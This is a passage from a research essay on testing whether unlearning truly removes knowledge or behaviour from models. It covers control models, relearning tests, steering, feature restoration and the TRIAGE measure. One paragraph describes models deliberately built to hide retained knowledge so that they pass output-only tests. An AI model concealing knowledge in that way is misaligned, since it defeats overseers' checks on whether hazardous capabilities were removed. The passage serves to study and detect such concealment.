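Yang and Yeung detected such leftovers by ranking the model's loss on forgotten facts against its loss on similar facts it had never learned. Their first design could not have rejected any model. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Because they tested up to 20 versions at once, they needed a p-value of 1/400 or lower. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 versions.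 Before running the experiment, an evaluator should check that the test can reject a model that still has leftovers.

Even with better wordings, a test of outputs can miss deliberate concealment. Yang and Yeung built models that kept all their knowledge but lowered by a fixed amount the score of each answer they were supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and seed, such a model passed every test based only on outputs. It would have failed a relearning test, because it regains the answers at once.

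### Checking the never-trained control

Researchers should run every test on the control before the treated model. Yang and Yeung originally required unlearned models to stay within fixed limits on damage. When they applied all the limits to their control, the never-trained reference, it passed in only 1 of 45 cases. In 41 cases, even the model from before unlearning exceeded the limit for loss on the facts it was supposed to keep. The limits were so strict that no model was likely to pass.

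The control also varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt it, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 in the most variable model family. A treated model that differs from one control by less than this may be within the normal range. Calculating the recovery ratio therefore requires several controls, each trained from a different seed.

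A control model that was never trained on the removed data may also predict some of it. On the TOFU benchmark, the official control had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on answers about the authors to be forgotten, compared with about 8 on questions of a new kind, because much of each answer can be guessed from the style of the other answers. An evaluator who required a model to be unable to predict any part of these answers would reject every method on this benchmark, including retraining from scratch.

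If a control model is too expensive to train, developers can still estimate how guessable a fact is. Yang and Yeung gave the base model supporting evidence for each fact in its prompt and compared its loss with that of the model that had learned the fact in training. In a controlled test, the gap between these losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the control and the trained model. If the gap is small, correct answers after unlearning may come from inference rather than memory.

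Withholding data can even cause a model to learn something extra. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves this with an artificial dataset in which a simple cue always predicts the right label. A more complex pattern predicts the label in most of the data, but a small group of strong counterexamples cancels it out. A model trained on all the data uses the simple cue, while a model trained without the counterexamples relies mainly on the complex pattern, which the first model never learned. A treated model may therefore differ from the control because it lacks something the control learned, not because it kept something that should have been removed.

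### Ordinary changes, then deliberate relearning

Once the residual rate is low, the evaluator should give the treated model, an untreated copy and the control the same training on unrelated data, then measure the behaviour again. The data should contain no examples of the behaviour and should not have been used to tune the intervention.

Small changes to the model are worth trying first because they take little effort. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work in which quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, restored knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned, and a case where one fine-tuning step was enough to do so.

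Next, the evaluator runs the relearning test on the treated model and several controls, at a range of learning rates, and plots how often the behaviour appears against the number of training examples. The curves need to extend well past the first few hundred examples, because the corrections that He and colleagues compared still looked alike in that range.

Slow relearning is evidence of removal only if the model still learns other things normally. Dolgova and colleagues tested whether image classifiers could still do so after unlearning a fifth of their training data. They kept each model's internal features fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. The original model and models retrained without the unwanted data reached 90% accuracy, but models treated with one common unlearning method reached only 75%.

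Held-out recovery, a test designed by Deeb and Roger, retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the others. An example based on the work of Dolgova and colleagues shows why this can distinguish models with identical outputs. Suppose two models both output 1 for each of two images. Model A represents the images internally as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its final layer adds the two numbers. Model B represents both images as (1, 0). One training step on the first image lowers the first weight of each model's final layer from 1 to 0.9. Model A now outputs 0.9 and 1, while model B outputs 0.9 and 0.9. Training on the first image changed the output for the second only in model B, where the two images share a representation.

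Dolgova and colleagues prove that two models with equal outputs keep equal outputs after every such step only if the overlap between each pair of inputs is the same in both models. They then retrained final layers on half of the forgotten images and tested the models on all of those images. The models whose features differed most from those of the retrained models also differed most from them in accuracy, except for those produced by one method that had barely changed the original model. Inserting missing features and deleting leftover ones brought the models they tested closer to the retrained ones, which is stronger evidence than the correlation.

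For a disposition, the evaluator can split situations instead of facts, for example by retraining the model to flatter people about their poems and then testing it on business plans. Flattery may spread from poems to business plans even in a control model that never had the disposition, so only a faster or wider spread than in the control suggests that something remained.

### Backup parts and outside help

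If an intervention disables specific components, the evaluator should also disable the suspected backups, using the co-ablation method described in the previous section. If the behaviour persists when only the main components are disabled but disappears when the backups are disabled too, the original intervention did not remove it.

An evaluator can also use ablation to look for a part of the network that hides the behaviour. If an unlearned model only diverts the answer near the output, restoring the late layers to their original weights, or switching off the components that changed most, should bring the behaviour back. The evaluator should make the same changes in the control, because the original late layers may themselves carry some of the behaviour.

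A system can also get what it lacks from outside. Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017) note in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* that an embryo without a working gene may develop normally because its mother left working mRNA in the egg. The closest equivalent in a language model is information in the prompt. An evaluator can add the missing knowledge to the prompt gradually, for example one sentence of a scientific abstract, then two, then all of it. If the treated model needs only one sentence and the control needs the full abstract, some of the knowledge probably survived. If the treated model needs as much help as the control, the test shows no sign of stored knowledge.

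If the model succeeds when given the full abstract, the claim that it no longer stores certain facts could still be true, but the claim that it can no longer help someone who has those facts is false.

### Steering a model that supposedly has nothing left to steer

Geneticists can apply a knockdown to an animal that already lacks the target gene. According to Gene Tools, a company that makes morpholinos for knockdowns, any further effect means either that the morpholino acts on something else or that the animal still has some working gene. Stainier and colleagues call any further effect off-target by definition, provided the mutation disables the gene, but they warn that it is hard to prove that it does. In a network, the main reason to run this control is to check whether the "knockout" was complete.

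The evaluator steers the model against the behaviour it supposedly lacks. If removal is complete, steering should have no more effect than it does in a control model never trained on the behaviour. A larger effect specific to the behaviour suggests that some of the original structure remains.

A rate of zero cannot fall, so the test needs a more sensitive measure, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply. It also needs a random direction of the same length, to show what any disturbance of that size would do. In an invented example, steering against flattery lowers the log-probability by 1.2 in the treated model, and random steering lowers it by 0.3. In the control, the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. The specific further effect is

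(1.2 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.8.

Steering strength matters as much as a morpholino's dose. In *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis*, the researchers kept the dose low enough to avoid a significant rise in p53, a gene that responds to cell damage. At that dose, the knockdown stunted certain arteries less in fish with a disabled tmem33 gene than in fish with a working copy, as one would expect if the knockdown acted mainly through its target. An evaluator should likewise use the weakest steering that clearly works in the original model.

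It is hard to choose a steering direction that works for both the treated model and the control. The treated model is usually a modified copy of the original, so the original's steering direction may still be meaningful in it. A control trained from different random weights represents information differently, so the same direction could correspond to anything. Training the original and the control from a shared checkpoint, saved before any training on the behaviour, would reduce this problem. Researchers could instead calculate a new direction in each model, but in a model without the behaviour it may be mostly noise.

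Even if steering has no specific effect, the behaviour could still survive through another route, as refusals apparently did in the models that Glass and colleagues steered. The control can therefore show that some of the behaviour remains, but it can't prove that none does.

### Restoring a model's internal features

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish suppression from removal inside image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on a very large image collection, fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes, and used 12 methods to make it forget one of them. The forgotten class was birds in one dataset and petrol pumps in another.

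They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most specific to the forgotten class. Switching these features off in the original model lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the others, so the features did matter. For each test image, they then changed the features in the unlearned model to

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

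and let the remaining layers finish the classification. If the model recognised the class again, they concluded that the method had only suppressed it. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before and after they restored the features at layer 10, the deepest layer they tested.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |
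| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After most methods, models recognised the forgotten class again. Models retrained from the pretrained network without any images of that class also recognised it again, which Jang and colleagues attribute to features that survived from pretraining. They conclude that EU-K achieved deletion.

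Both conclusions are open to doubt because the test puts information from the original model into the unlearned one. For a bird image, the inserted features come from a model that recognises birds, and the formula exaggerates them. If a feature's value is 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original, the test sets it to 21. High accuracy therefore shows that later layers can turn a very strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model still detects birds by itself. Running the test on a network that had never seen birds, even in pretraining, would show how much of the effect the inserted signal creates.

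A low score is ambiguous too. The layers that EU-K reset might represent information differently from the original model, making the original's features unusable there, while earlier layers still detect birds. The result for Bad-T suggests this kind of problem, because restoring the features lowered its accuracy on birds from 9.5% to zero. If there had simply been no surviving knowledge to recover, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

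Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond this type of image classifier, and that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights. A restoration test is most useful for choosing which models to examine further. A relearning test could then show whether the EU-K model learns birds as slowly as a network never trained on them.

### Measuring where unlearning changed the model

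TRIAGE, which Ataee and Triantafillou published in September 2026, measures whether unlearning mainly changed how a model handles the unwanted subject. It uses three collections of text: the material to be forgotten, harmless material from the same field, and general text.

TRIAGE's main measure is the squared gradient of the loss for each weight, averaged over a collection of text. A large value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts that text. TRIAGE reports the relative change in the whole list of values from before to after unlearning. A second measure does the same for curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes, but it does not affect the classification.

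Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes. In their main experiment, they applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They then retrained 11 of the resulting models on 50 of the forgotten documents. The table gives one example per class and the range of accuracy that the class regained.

| Class | Example | Change on forgotten text | Change on related text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained by the class (points) |
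|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Partly localised | RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 27.4 |
| Mostly collateral | DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damage everywhere | Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

A small recovery is not enough to establish removal, as the table shows. Models in the first class regained nothing because they had forgotten almost nothing, while models in the last class had stopped working properly. RMU, the only method whose change was larger on the forgotten text than on the related text, regained 27 points.

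Across the 11 models, larger internal changes on the forgotten text went with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). If these changes indicated removal, they should have gone with less recovery. Part of the correlation probably comes from methods that removed nothing, which left nothing to recover.

The measure also matches behaviour poorly. Across the 12 methods, the internal difference between forgotten and related text was almost uncorrelated with the difference in accuracy (−0.13). DPO changed the model's internal processing of related text far more than that of the target text, yet accuracy fell less on related questions (6.6%) than on target questions (9.3%). TRIAGE may have detected hidden damage in that case, or a change with no practical effect.

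Ataee and Triantafillou state that TRIAGE measures change, not removal, and that there is no ground truth for where knowledge lies in a network. TRIAGE's classifications also depend on the model. RMU was partly localised in the Llama models, mostly collateral in Zephyr-7B and almost without effect in Qwen3-32B. TRIAGE can indicate that a model is too damaged for its relearning curve to be very informative, but testing for removal still requires the curve.

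### One experiment across four depths

Nobody has compared prompting, steering, fine-tuning and pretraining on the same behaviour under equal conditions. Such a comparison would need a habit that a control model can avoid learning, which rules out ordinary flattery. Researchers could invent one by adding dialogues to the pretraining text in which the answerer abandons a correct answer whenever the other speaker claims to belong to a fictional society. A control model pretrained on the same text without these dialogues would never see the habit.

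One further set of dialogues, in which the answerer politely stands firm, could supply all four interventions:

- **Prompting:** an instruction to stand firm, with several of the dialogues as examples.
- **Steering:** a direction calculated from the difference between the two sets of dialogues, which the researchers write into the weights.
- **Fine-tuning:** supervised training of the finished model on the corrective dialogues.
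- **Pretraining:** the corrective dialogues mixed into the original text from the start, alongside those that teach the habit.

Simply filtering out the habit would not work as the pretraining intervention, because a perfect filter would produce the control itself, whose recovery ratio is 1 by definition.

The researchers should start with the pretraining version because it is the most expensive to adjust. If it lowers the habit from 80% to 15%, they can tune the other three to reach 15%. A target above zero leaves room to see further changes, and 2,000 test questions would measure it to within about 1.6 points. The four models should also have similar general ability and accept valid corrections equally often, because a model that simply resists correction could appear to have lost the habit. Researchers who match the initial effects can't also match the number of corrective dialogues, so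 they should report that number.

Every model would then go through the same unrelated training and, in a separate test, the same relearning on increasing numbers of habit dialogues. The prompt would stay in place throughout, although anyone who can delete it can restore the habit without any training examples. The treated models start at 15% and the control may start lower, so the researchers should count the examples each model needs to go from 15% to 60%. They should also give a copy of the control the corrective fine-tuning, to detect any resistance that comes from the training itself.

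Experimenters should repeat the whole procedure at least five times, starting from new random weights each time. Each repetition requires three pretraining runs: one with the habit, one with the habit and the corrective dialogues, and the control. If two depths were equal, the one predicted beforehand to do better would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five repetitions.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
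|---|---|
| Persistence and recovery ratio both rise with depth in nearly every repetition | Deeper intervention makes the suppression of this behaviour more durable |
| Persistence rises with depth, but all recovery ratios stay far below 1 | Deeper interventions survive ordinary use better, but none removes the behaviour |
| Only the pretraining version has a ratio near 1 | An early correction can prevent the structure from forming, while later ones leave it in place |
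| Fine-tuning does as well as pretraining, or better | Acting earlier has no advantage once the initial effects match, so earlier results may reflect the amount of data or the choice of method |
| A ratio is well above 1, and the control with corrective fine-tuning also resists | The training added resistance, which may hide structure that remains |
| The order of the depths changes between repetitions | Depth does not reliably predict durability for this behaviour |

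Random birthdays were easier to unlearn than real facts, so an invented habit may likewise be easier to remove than one with many connections to the model's other knowledge. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with a capability, such as a small artificial language, and with larger models if the first results differ between depths.
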